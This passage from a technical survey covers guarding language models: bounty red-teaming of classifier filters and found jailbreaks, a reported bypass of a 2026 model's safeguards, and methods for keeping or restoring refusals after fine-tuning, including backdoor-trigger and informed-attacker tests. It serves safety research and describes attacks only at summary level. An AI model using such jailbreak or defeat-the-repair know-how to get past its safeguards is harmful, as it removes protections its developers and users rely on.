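Red teamers, who were offered rewards of up to $35,000, spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk weakness, which Cunningham's team defines as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight.

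One high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate of the four systems, but the counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. At the two-classifier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 such weaknesses on average, so finding one is unsurprising. Even at the oldest system's rate, the chance of finding no more than one would be about 12% if attempts were independent. The team also changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds, which makes the rates harder to compare.

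Bounties can miss jailbreaks that a more determined attacker would find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The first paper also reported no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic later reported that a bounty on that generation had produced one.

Successful attacks often make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks on the older filter. The researchers worry about the gap between those two scores because it suggests that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

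Some failures arose outside the classifier. In the first bounty, a software error let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and this at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Cunningham's team recommends testing the complete system for such errors. It also considers regular human red teaming essential, because developers who rely on artificial tests may build a filter that works well only on those tests.

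### Updating a filter under pressure

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but a technique for getting past its safeguards led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the model returned on 1 July, less than a month after its release, with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

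According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A company spokesperson had already told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while Anthropic adapted its classifiers to new threats.

Reducing the false alarms took longer. On 7 August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, but continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology that could also help someone cause harm (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). This boundary is hard to draw because researchers sometimes have to produce the compounds that cause a disease to study a treatment, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* points out.

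Anthropic updated the safeguards again on 1 September, when it released new models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting with conservative safeguards and would improve them over time. Blocking the known technique had taken weeks, and easing the cybersecurity restrictions took another two months. The reductions are in interruptions to users, so they don't show whether attacks became easier.

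## Cheaper ways to preserve or restore safety in a fine-tuned model

A run-time filter has to check every exchange for as long as a model is in use. Someone who fine-tunes an aligned model can also try to preserve its refusals during training, or restore them afterwards, for a small one-off cost. The original developer has already paid for a policy, labels and red teaming, and the model's parameters hold the results. Cheap methods reuse those results, although most still need some safety information from outside.

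### Removing the part of an update that weakens safety

A training step can improve a model at its task while making it less safe. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, look for this conflict at every step by comparing the gradient of the task loss, g_task, with the gradient of a safety loss, g_safe. A negative dot product means that the step would raise the safety loss. The method then replaces the task gradient with:

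g′_task = g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

This removes the component that opposes safety and leaves the rest. The training step uses g′_task + ρ g_safe, where the weight ρ is normally 1.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with g_task = (3, 1) and g_safe = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −2 and ‖g_safe‖² is 2, so the corrected task gradient is (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2), which is at right angles to g_safe. Adding g_safe gives (1, 3). With a learning rate of 0.01, one step changes the losses by approximately these amounts:

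| Gradient used | Task loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Task only, (3, 1) | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| Task plus safety, uncorrected, (2, 2) | −0.08 | 0 |
| Task plus safety, corrected, (1, 3) | −0.06 | −0.02 |

The correction makes the model safer at the price of slower learning on the task.

Yi's team tested SafeGrad by training a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters to classify film reviews, using 1,000 training items of which between 5% and 25% were harmful. A judge model then checked the fine-tuned model's answers to 1,000 harmful requests. After ordinary fine-tuning, between 35% and 54% of the answers were unsafe. With 100 safety examples mixed into the data, the rate was 3.1% when 5% of the items were harmful and 37.5% when 25% were. With SafeGrad, the rate never went above 4.4%, and average task accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

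Some of that advantage may come from giving safety more weight. SafeGrad uses a batch of safety examples at every step, while 100 examples mixed into 1,000 items make up only about a tenth of the training data. The correction also matters less when the data are clean. On harmless data the two gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.02, so on average there was no conflict to remove. The online shop, whose dialogues are probably harmless, would benefit mainly from the added safety loss.

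The choice of safety loss made a large difference. A developer can train the model to copy written refusals, or to match the original model's whole probability distribution over next tokens:

L_safe(θ) = average over x of D_KL(p_original(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x))

Here x is a harmful request, and the divergence D_KL is zero when the two distributions are identical. A copied refusal that starts with "I" shows only that "I" was the right token. The original model's distribution might give "I" a probability of 90%, "Sorry" 9% and "Sure" 0.01%, which also specifies how unlikely a compliant opening should be. With 10 safety examples, training on copied refusals left 31.5% of answers unsafe, while matching the original model's distribution left 4.6%. Matching with 20 examples left 3.5%, and using up to 200 brought no further improvement. The differences beyond 10 examples are small enough to be chance,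 so 10 may do as well as 20.

Matching takes more computation because the original model also has to process every safety example. In one comparison with 100 safety examples, Yi and colleagues measured GPU memory multiplied by time. Ordinary fine-tuning used 7.3 gigabyte-hours and had an unsafe rate of 54.1%. SafeGrad with copied refusals used 14.4 gigabyte-hours and had an unsafe rate of 11.7%, while SafeGrad with matching used 27.7 gigabyte-hours and had an unsafe rate of 4.4%.

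Twenty examples may not be enough for other kinds of requests, because the harmful training items, the safety examples and the test requests all came from versions of BeaverTails.

### Safety examples that the model writes itself

A team without any safety examples can use the original model to generate them. This is a form of generative replay, an older idea from continual learning research in which a model generates examples of what it has already learned and trains on them alongside new material. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) applies it to refusals.

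The aligned model writes requests about chosen safety topics and answers them. Filters remove requests that are garbled, repetitive or off topic. A guard model then flags unsafe answers, and the researchers replace these with safe ones. Finally, they mix the examples into the task data, at 10% of the total. For the shop, that would be about 1,100 examples alongside 10,000 dialogues.

The researchers fine-tuned four models on five harmless tasks, such as school mathematics and medical questions, and tested them on four sets of harmful requests. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers.

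| Model | No safety data | Aegis, a public dataset | Model's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95% | 2.53% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28% | 3.62% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41% | 11.78% | 10.70% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54% | 12.81% | 13.68% |

OLMo is the only one of the four models whose developer has published the original alignment data. Mixing in those data gave 0.60%, so the model's own examples were at least as good as the originals. Task accuracy usually fell by less than a percentage point, but Mistral's fell from 82% to 73% on one language task.

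For Llama, most of the improvement came from the guard model. Llama's own unedited examples lowered the unsafe rate only from 6.28% to 5.91%. Discarding the answers that the guard model flagged lowered it to 4.99%, and replacing them with safe ones lowered it to 0.58%. That makes sense, because a model that sometimes answers harmful requests will reproduce the same mistakes in its own examples. OLMo was already safer, and its unedited examples were nearly as good as the corrected ones. Replay alone can therefore preserve good behaviour, but improving on the original model requires an outside judge.

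Adding more of these examples did not always help. When Fang and colleagues raised the share from 10% to 30% while training Llama on mathematics, its unsafe rate on one set of disguised requests rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They suggest that too much extra data blurs the model's safety boundaries. Another reason could be a shortage of corrected answers, which are meant to supply half the examples but usually make up less than 10% of what the model writes.

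### Correcting the weights after training

A team that has already fine-tuned a model can try to restore its safety by editing its weights. Safe LoRA, the best-known method of this kind, needs no safety examples or further training. It uses the weights of the aligned model and of the base model it was made from. The difference between them, V = W_aligned − W_base, shows the directions in which alignment changed the weights.

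For each layer, the method projects the adapter's update onto those directions and measures the cosine similarity between the update and its projection. If the similarity is below a threshold, the projection replaces the update. Suppose the alignment directions lie along a horizontal axis and the threshold is 0.7. An update of (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.8 with its projection, so the method leaves it unchanged. An update of (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.6, so the method replaces it with (0.6, 0), which discards everything the model learned in the vertical direction.

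The difference in weights is an imprecise guide to safety because alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions. *CSULoRA* (2026), which describes a similar correction, calls this difference only a proxy that may be noisy, incomplete or mixed up with other learning.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tested Safe LoRA on four small models and four harmless tasks. They tried several training settings and reported both the safest and the most accurate corrected model. Each cell shows task accuracy, then the share of unsafe answers.

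| Model and task | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA, safest | Safe LoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 68.5%, 6.9% | 49.7%, 2.5% | 67.8%, 3.2% |
| Llama 8B, science | 74.1%, 3.6% | 67.7%, 3.3% | 69.9%, 6.7% |
| Qwen 4B, mathematics | 72.8%, 8.5% | 78.1%, 6.6% | 79.1%, 6.9% |
| Qwen 8B, science | 77.7%, 5.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% | 75.9%, 9.7% |

In the best cases, the correction barely reduced accuracy. In the worst case, Qwen 8B on science, it made the model both less accurate and less safe. The original Llama model scored 45.9% on mathematics before fine-tuning, and the safest corrected version lost most of the improvement over that score.

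Some apparent safety gains have little to do with refusals. After training on multiple-choice questions, one Qwen model answered safety questions with single letters, and the judge model classified many of those answers as unsafe. Safe LoRA lowered the Qwen model's unsafe rate from 48.7% to 4.5%, but much of that drop probably came from the model writing sentences again.

Safe LoRA protected models poorly against harmful training data. In the GradShield experiments, Hu and colleagues found that after training on openly harmful answers, attacks succeeded 99% of the time with Safe LoRA, no better than with no defence. On the obedient-character examples, it lowered the rate only from 75% to 62%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which an attacker had trained models to misbehave only when a request contained a hidden trigger. Safe LoRA lowered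 the failure rate on four of five models, but the rate stayed high on every model except Qwen.

Merging is simpler. It takes a weighted average of the aligned and fine-tuned weights:

W_merged = α W_aligned + (1 − α) W_tuned = W_aligned + (1 − α) ΔW

The right-hand side shows that merging a model with its own starting point only shrinks the update ΔW. If α is 0.3, every weight keeps 70% of its change. Some versions merge only selected layers. Shrinking is also a useful baseline for more elaborate corrections. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a projection in the style of Safe LoRA that reduced the update by the same amount. The projection worked better on models after ordinary harmful fine-tuning, but no better when the attacker had planned for a repair.

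Masking changes only selected parameters, either by resetting them to their original values or by removing them, which is called pruning. Antidote prunes parameters associated with harmful behaviour, so it needs data that bring out that behaviour. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares both approaches on a Llama 2 model trained to write database queries. Antidote lowered the attack success rate from 15.4% to 10.8%, but the task score fell from 99.4 to 92.5. A method that resets parameters did better on both, at 2.1% and 96.8, but added 1.3 hours of GPU time. Pruning is also riskier than projection because removing the wrong parameters does permanent damage.

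### Repairing a model with one example

Zhang's team was testing these methods as rivals to its own, which is to fine-tune the damaged model again on a single refusal. The team started with 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, each with a refusal written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. It then looked for the example z that would minimise, apart from a small regularising term:

E_harmful[D_KL(p_original ‖ p_repaired)] + E_task[D_KL(p_tuned ‖ p_repaired)]

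p_repaired is the model after training on z. The first term is small when the repaired model responds to harmful requests as the original did, and the second is small when it still handles the task like the fine-tuned model. The selected example was a general question about getting past security checks, with a two-sentence refusal. Training the model on that one example for ten passes added only a minute or two of GPU time.

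The researchers measured attack success on the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used in 2023, none of which appeared in the pool of 256.

| Model | Original | After chat summaries | Repaired | After 100 harmful examples | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

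The repair made each model slightly safer than it had been before fine-tuning, without lowering scores on the summary task. It worked equally well when the model had been fine-tuned on 1,000 harmful examples. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least 10 examples, so the researchers used 10 to repair a GPT-4.1 model that had been fine-tuned to write database queries. The repair reduced its attack success rate from 12.4% to 0%.

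The choice of example affects how much safety improves. Three general refusals reduced one Llama 2 model's attack success rate from 95.2% to between 0% and 0.3%. Refusals about one kind of harm left it between 0.6%, for illegal activity, and 16.4%, for malware. Using more examples hardly improved safety and made the models worse at their tasks.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result with the structure of the safety gradient. They break the gradient for one refusal into separate directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, and calculate how much of the total the k strongest hold:

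share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (sum of all σᵢ²)

In Llama 3.1, the 20 strongest directions held 92%. The directions for a single general refusal overlapped by 83–88% with those for the average of the whole pool and pointed almost opposite to the gradient from harmful examples. On this account, different refusals push a model in nearly the same direction, so a single refusal example can replace many.

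The overlap is the more informative finding, because each token adds at most one direction to the gradient of a weight matrix, so a short example can never produce many directions. The explanation also fits the recovery experiments by Guo and colleagues, which suggested that safety behaviour survives fine-tuning and that a few examples are enough to reactivate it.

The study's main weakness is that it did not measure how often the repaired model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful. Ten passes over one refusal could easily make a model too cautious. When the researchers added the safety direction directly to the weights, adding slightly too much made the model reject many harmless requests. The harmful test requests were also plainly worded, so the results don't show whether the repair protects against disguised ones.

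### What the cheap methods still need

All of these methods depend on the original aligned model or on safety data from another one.

| Method | Safety information from outside | Access to earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | 10 to 100 harmful requests, with refusals if the model copies them | Original model's probabilities throughout training, unless it copies refusals |
| Generative replay | A list of safety topics and a guard model | Original model, to write the examples |
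| Safe LoRA | None beyond the original alignment | Weights of both the aligned and the base model |
| Merging | None beyond the original alignment | Weights of the aligned model |
| Masking | Data for finding the harmful parameters | Aligned weights, if it resets parameters |
| One-example repair | One refusal, chosen from 256 with the help of harmful requests and task data | Original model, to choose the example |

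The one-example repair is the easiest method for an outsider to try, because anyone can reuse a published refusal without repeating the search. In Zhang's tests, examples chosen with other models' refusals worked almost as well. Safe LoRA can't be used if the developer has not released the base model. For a hosted model, the provider would have to run most of these methods.

Most of the evidence comes from models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, or up to 14 billion in Lee and colleagues' experiments. The one-example repair is a partial exception, since it was tested on GPT-4.1 and also worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The methods are hard to rank because researchers rarely test them on the same data. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 24 recent defences and found that more than 60% were tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence used.

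In their own comparison, the results depended heavily on the test conditions. Lisa, a method that alternates between task data and safety data, roughly halved the attack success rate, from 38.5% to 18.6%, in one test where 30% of the training data were harmful. But when all the training data were harmless, the attack success rate with Lisa reached 39%, compared with at most 25% with ordinary LoRA.

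### Later fine-tuning and attackers who know the defence

A repaired model can lose its safety again the next time someone fine-tunes it. Zhang's tests stopped after one repair, and the tests of SafeGrad and GR-SAP stopped after one round of fine-tuning. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes SafeAnchor, a method for handling safety losses that build up over several rounds. SafeAnchor updates its estimate of the safety-related directions after each round, and trains on safety examples again if the model becomes less safe. A team that controls every round could also repeat the one-example repair each time, since it takes only minutes. This would not help once the weights are public, because anyone can then fine-tune the model again and leave it unrepaired.

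Lee's team examined what happens when an attacker knows about the defence. They located the layers from which refusals could be recovered in six damaged models, then fine-tuned the original models again with those layers frozen. With 100 harmful examples, refusals still fell almost to zero because training did the damage in the remaining layers. Freezing helped a Llama model when only 5% of its 100 training items were harmful. The model still refused 74–92% of harmful requests, compared with 8–14% when 15% of the items were harmful. Freezing these layers could protect a customer whose data accidentally contain a few harmful items, but not a provider whose customer adds them on purpose.

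The same study tested a repair that removes the two strongest directions from a model's update. After a short training run on harmful data, it brought refusals back to 76–100% in four models. Ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair, which restored only 35% of the original refusals when a Llama model trained for eight passes instead of three. An attacker who had prepared for the repair defeated it completely. A warning system based on the shape of the update caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs. One of the study's own repairs refused 98% of harmful requests but also 66% of harmless ones. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend testing any such defence against an informed attacker and checking it for over-refusal.

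The online shop has no reason to attack its own model, so these methods suit it better than they suit a provider with unknown customers. It could fine-tune with moderate settings, test the result, apply the one-example repair if refusals have weakened, and then test again with both harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them. But restoring the original model's behaviour cannot add a rule that the model never learned, such as withholding a customer's address from someone who claims to be a courier. To teach the model such a rule, the shop has to supply its own examples or a written policy.

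## Training from written policies and the model's own judgement

The online shop can state its courier rule in one sentence, but writing and checking hundreds of example conversations that teach the rule takes much longer. Several methods now train a model from a written policy or a few simple signals, without having people write the safe responses. Their developers argue that a language model has already learned a lot about what is unsafe, so training only has to get the model to use what it has learned.

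### What a model already knows

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, trace this knowledge to pre-training, because the text models learn from contains so much discussion of danger, crime and harm. They point out that models can recognise their own unsafe answers, and that harmful and harmless requests produce different internal states. This is consistent with the recovery experiments by Guo and colleagues, in which 10 safety examples restored a model's refusals.

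Changing only a model's instructions is a more direct test. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) put a safety policy in front of every request to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Its average rate of unsafe responses on four sets of harmful requests fell from 23.9% to 7.5% without any training, so the model could already recognise as harmful many of the requests it had been answering. Some of the change was general caution, because the model also fully answered fewer harmless but alarming-sounding requests (82.4%, down from 96.4%).

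*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found an instruction that turned a small Qwen3 model's answers from unsafe to safe on 77.5% of harmful requests. This doesn't show that the model can recognise harm, because the instruction told it that the request was harmful and that it must refuse. The policy that Wu's team used left the model to work out whether a request broke the policy.

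The argument is also limited to knowledge the model already has, as Tan and colleagues' work on drug names illustrates. If a model does not know that acetomorphine is heroin, training cannot bring that knowledge out. The same is true of rules specific to one organisation, such as the shop's courier rule.

### Training a model to act as if it had read the policy

Wu and colleagues' PolicyAlign is a form of self-distillation, which trains a model to behave without special instructions the way it behaves with them. Like Constitutional Classifiers, it starts from written rules, but it changes the model itself instead of adding a filter.

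A frontier model such as GPT-5.4 first reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it, with different kinds of harm, degrees of severity and wordings. The model being trained then answers each request twice, once with the policy in front of it and once without. The method scores the request by comparing how probable the two answers are for the model without the policy:

s(x) = ℓ(y_own | x) − ℓ(y_policy | x)

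Here ℓ is the average log probability per token, y_own is the answer written without the policy, and y_policy is the answer written with it. If the tokens of the model's own answer have a typical probability of 0.8 and those of the policy-guided answer 0.2, the score is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If the model already refuses and the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.13. PolicyAlign keeps the highest-scoring requests because the policy changes the model's behaviour most on those.

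In training, the model without the policy (the student) writes an answer ŷ. A copy that can see the policy C (the teacher) gives its own probabilities for every next token of that answer. The student learns to reduce the difference:

L(θ) = E[Σₜ D_KL(p_θ(· | x, ŷ_<t) ‖ p_teacher(· | x, C, ŷ_<t))]

This is the reverse form of the divergence, which averages over the student's outputs and penalises it for producing those to which the teacher assigns low probability. Suppose the student is equally likely to comply or refuse, while the teacher would comply 1% of the time. The divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.99), or about 1.61. It falls to about 0.04 when the student complies 5% of the time. SafeGrad's safety loss uses the forward form, which averages over the teacher's outputs and penalises the student for assigning too little probability to any of them.

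Wu's team based its general policy on a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. General ability is the average score on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics.

| Method | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests fully answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8% |
| Policy in every prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9% |
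| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a policy-based reward | 7.5% | 82.0% | 43.6% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6% |

PolicyAlign was only about one percentage point safer than ordinary fine-tuning on the frontier model's safe answers. Its larger advantage was in preserving the model's abilities. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the mathematics score from 53.4% to 40.4%, whereas PolicyAlign left it at 54.2%. But PolicyAlign doubled the share of harmless requests that the original model refused, from 5.6% to 11.2%. The average unsafe rate combines plain requests, which the trained model never answered harmfully, with two sets of disguised requests, on which attacks succeeded 12.4% and 15.4% of the time.

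Much of the safety came from choosing the right requests. With the same training budget but randomly chosen requests, the attack success rates on the two disguised sets were about 26% and 28%, worse than the 13.7% and 17.8% from ordinary fine-tuning. Increasing the number of requests from 500 to 1,000 helped more than increasing it from 1,000 to 2,000.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional codes for medicine, law and finance. The average harmfulness of answers to one set of harmful finance requests fell from 4.3 to 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained model still fully answered 99.3% of harmless finance requests, compared with 85.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. An average of 2.2 is still well above the lowest score, so a bank would need other safeguards as well.

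Training a 7-billion-parameter model with PolicyAlign took about 10 hours on one A100 processor, or about $20 at an assumed $2 an hour, excluding the fee for using a frontier model to write the requests. The shop could afford to train a model on its courier rule this way. It would have to check whether the model also refuses acceptable requests, since PolicyAlign trains only on requests that violate the policy.

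### How self-distillation reduces the safety tax

To find out why this kind of training does less damage to a model's reasoning, Fu's team compared it with ThinkSafe, an earlier method. In ThinkSafe, a model writes its own refusals under a special instruction, a guard model filters them, and the model then trains on the remaining text, which stays fixed during training.

Training on fixed text gives every token the same weight, although only a few tokens decide whether a response is safe. Fu and colleagues measured how much a small Qwen3 model's predictions differed from those of a copy given a safety instruction. The difference was greatest in the first 10 tokens and had faded by about the 30th. It was especially large at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". In a 300-token refusal, about 90% of the loss terms in ordinary fine-tuning would therefore come from tokens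 that hardly affect safety, but each of them can still change how the model writes and reasons.

On-policy self-distillation avoids much of this. The model trains on answers it has just written (hence "on-policy") and learns to match a copy of itself that has been given an instruction. The copy gets an instruction to refuse when the request is harmful and a different instruction to help when it is harmless. Where the copy would have continued the answer in the same way as the model, the divergence between them is close to zero and the parameters barely change.

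The researchers tested five reasoning models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Averaging their results gives this comparison:

| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| Answers from a stronger model | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
| The model's own fixed answers | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

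The safety tax was 4.5 percentage points with answers from a stronger model, 3.5 with the model's own fixed answers, and 0.4 with on-policy self-distillation. More than half of self-distillation's improvement over the model's own fixed answers came from one coding test. Each model wrote only one solution per problem on that test, so the true gain in reasoning may be smaller.

The method's success depends heavily on the instruction. Fu's team had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions and measured each one's "flip rate", the share of harmful requests on which it turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. They then trained the smallest model with 96 harmful requests and different instructions. The attack success rate on HarmBench was 73% with an instruction that flipped 11% of answers and about 5% with one that flipped 77.5%. Over-refusal also rose with the flip rate in the paper's detailed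 results, although the team reports that it did not. On one set of harmless requests, refusals went from 0.3% with the weak instruction to 23.5% with the strong one.

Self-distillation protected models best against attacks on the first few words of a response. When attackers forced a harmful opening, two of the Qwen3 models resisted every attempt. Against an attacker that kept revising its requests after seeing the model's answers, three of the five models did worse than they did with ThinkSafe.

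The teacher copy also has trouble correcting an answer that is already going wrong. In *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an untrained student wrote the beginning of an answer and the teacher was asked to finish it safely. The longer the student's part, the less often the teacher succeeded. Because the teacher's guidance is less reliable late in such an answer, *EOPSA* limits the student's part during training to the longest of three lengths at which the teacher still finishes at least 75% of answers safely. In one run, the limit was 128 tokens for the first 50 training steps and 1,024 after that.

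They also found that more than half of the strongest training signal came from differences in style or grammar that had nothing to do with safety. They therefore train only on the roughly 2% of tokens where the teacher turns towards refusing, examining the risk or naming the harm. With Qwen3-1.7B, this reduced unsafe answers to 8.9%, compared with 11.3% for Fu's method, and raised the average reasoning score from 59.9% to 61.7%. Before safety training, the score was 62.8%. The results were worse for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 14.6%.

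The method trains on very few tokens, but it saves much less time than that suggests because the model still has to write and process the tokens that the loss ignores. Compared with ordinary self-distillation on the same amount of data, training time fell by 28% and the time spent generating answers fell by 49%.

### Simple rewards for refusing and helping

AlphaAlign uses reinforcement learning and gives the model no policy to read. Its prompt asks the model to reason about whether a request is safe, and then to refuse or answer. Nobody scores the reasoning. The reward depends only on the format, the final answer and a label that marks the request as harmful or harmless:

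- harmful request: R = r_f F + r_a V
- harmless request: R = r_f F − r_a V + H

F is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise. V is 1 if the final answer is a refusal and 0 otherwise. The weights are r_f and r_a, and H is a bonus for usefulness. If both weights are 1 and the format is correct, a refusal earns 2 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, while an answer earns 1 for a harmful request and 1 plus any bonus for a harmless one.

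To set the bonus, the method uses a reward model to score several answers to the same harmless request. It subtracts the mean from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, so scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. It then sets negative values to zero so that a mediocre but safe answer does not lose reward.

Zhang and colleagues used about 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests, plus a public test of over-refusal, and needed fewer than 200 training steps. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 67.7% to 4.6%, while the share of harmless requests it handled correctly rose from 88.9% to 91.3%. They also used the safety reward alone to train a base model that had received no instruction or safety tuning, and it became safer than the version that had gone through its developer's full post-training. This result is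 some of the best evidence for latent safety knowledge, because the training contained no examples of safety reasoning for the model to copy.

The method had worse side effects on some models. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 8.3 percentage points lower on school mathematics after training. When Wu's team tried AlphaAlign on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it reduced unsafe answers to 8.0% but lowered the score on a harder mathematics test from 53.4% to 47.6%. The model also fully answered only 84.0% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests, down from 94.4%.

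### A loop of attacks and automatic scores

The methods described so far start from a fixed set of requests. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-MOA, which instead generates new attacks as the model changes. It was developed for models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

Each round starts with 1,000 harmful requests. One attacking model writes variations on them, and another disguises their purpose. The target model answers each disguised request several times. Llama Guard scores the answers for safety, and a second judge scores them for helpfulness. Successful attacks become training data for the two attackers. Answers with sufficiently different scores become preference pairs. Once 1,000 pairs have accumulated, the target model trains on them with a version of DPO that uses both scores. Over 15 rounds, each target model went through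 five to eight training stages.

The researchers first removed each model's safety alignment by training it on 15,582 harmful questions and answers, so that any safety they measured would come from the new method. Compared with these stripped models, Self-MOA improved safety scores on six sets of harmful requests by an average of 41.2%. It also beat models trained on about 70,000 human-labelled items from the Peking University project by 17.1%, with 6 to 11 times less data.

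Human raters were less positive about Self-MOA. On a five-point safety scale, they scored it 7.9% higher on average than the human-labelled baseline, but that lead came entirely from one model.

| Model | Self-MOA | Human-labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 3.20 | 2.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 3.30 | 3.67 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3.83 | 3.37 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3.67 | 3.80 |

Without Gemma 2, the averages are 3.60 and 3.61. The raters saw only 30 requests per model, with one rater for each, so small differences mean little. Roughly equal safety from a fraction of the data would still be a useful result. But by these scores, neither approach made these small models very safe, since a 3 on the raters' scale allows for minor safety concerns.

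Saha and colleagues warn that the method may perform differently on a model that still has its safety alignment. The online shop would start from such a model, so it may not see the same improvement.

### The outside help that remains

None of these methods needs people to write safe responses. They all depend on earlier human work or on other models.

| Method | How it determines what is unsafe | Other outside help |
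|---|---|---|
| PolicyAlign | A written policy | A frontier model to write requests |
| Self-distillation (Fu and colleagues) | Harmful or harmless labels on 40,000 requests | A stronger model to write instructions, a guard model to test them |
| EOPSA | Harmful requests from the same public dataset | A safety judge, a language model to list safety-related words |
| AlphaAlign | Harmful or harmless labels on about 6,000 requests | A list of refusal phrases, a reward model for helpfulness |
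| Self-MOA | A guard model | 12,400 seed attacks, 300 requests disguised by hand, a helpfulness judge |

Most of the dependence on outside supervision has therefore shifted to a form that is usually cheaper. At the rates estimated earlier for a two-minute judgement, labelling 6,000 requests once would cost between $1,800 and $18,000, while 6,000 specialist demonstrations at $100 each would cost $600,000. Labels on requests also stay valid when the model changes, whereas labels on responses apply only to those responses. A policy costs even less to apply to a new model, although people still have to agree on what it says.

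The drawback is that one mistake can now affect far more of the training. In AlphaAlign, suppose a share e of some kind of harmful request carries the wrong label. The average reward for refusing such a request is:

(1 − e) r_a − e r_a = (1 − 2e) r_a

If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, refusing still earns 80% of the full reward, and the model should learn the right behaviour. If 80% of the labels for investment scams are wrong because the labeller misunderstood the rule, the reward for refusing is −0.6 r_a and training teaches the model to help with scams. More data with the same error would only reinforce this behaviour. AlphaAlign's refusal check is also weak because it looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", so a response that apologises and then helps with a crime could pass as a refusal.

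Self-MOA counts an attack as a success only if Llama Guard marks at least one answer as unsafe, so the loop will not explore further any kind of harm that Llama Guard misses. The preference pairs could make that harm worse, because each pair ranks the more helpful answer higher and relies on the safety scores to correct the ranking. If Llama Guard gives detailed harmful instructions and a refusal the same safety score, the instructions rank higher.

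Using the same judge for training and testing would hide such errors. Fu's team used Llama Guard both to choose the instruction and to measure the harmfulness of the trained models, and acknowledges that the results may reflect Llama Guard's mistakes. Saha's team used a different model for its final safety scores and added human raters, and these checks revealed the weaker results for Gemma 3 and Llama. A model trained with PolicyAlign does not learn what its policy leaves out, and a judge that follows the same policy would not detect the omission.

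### Agents that design the training

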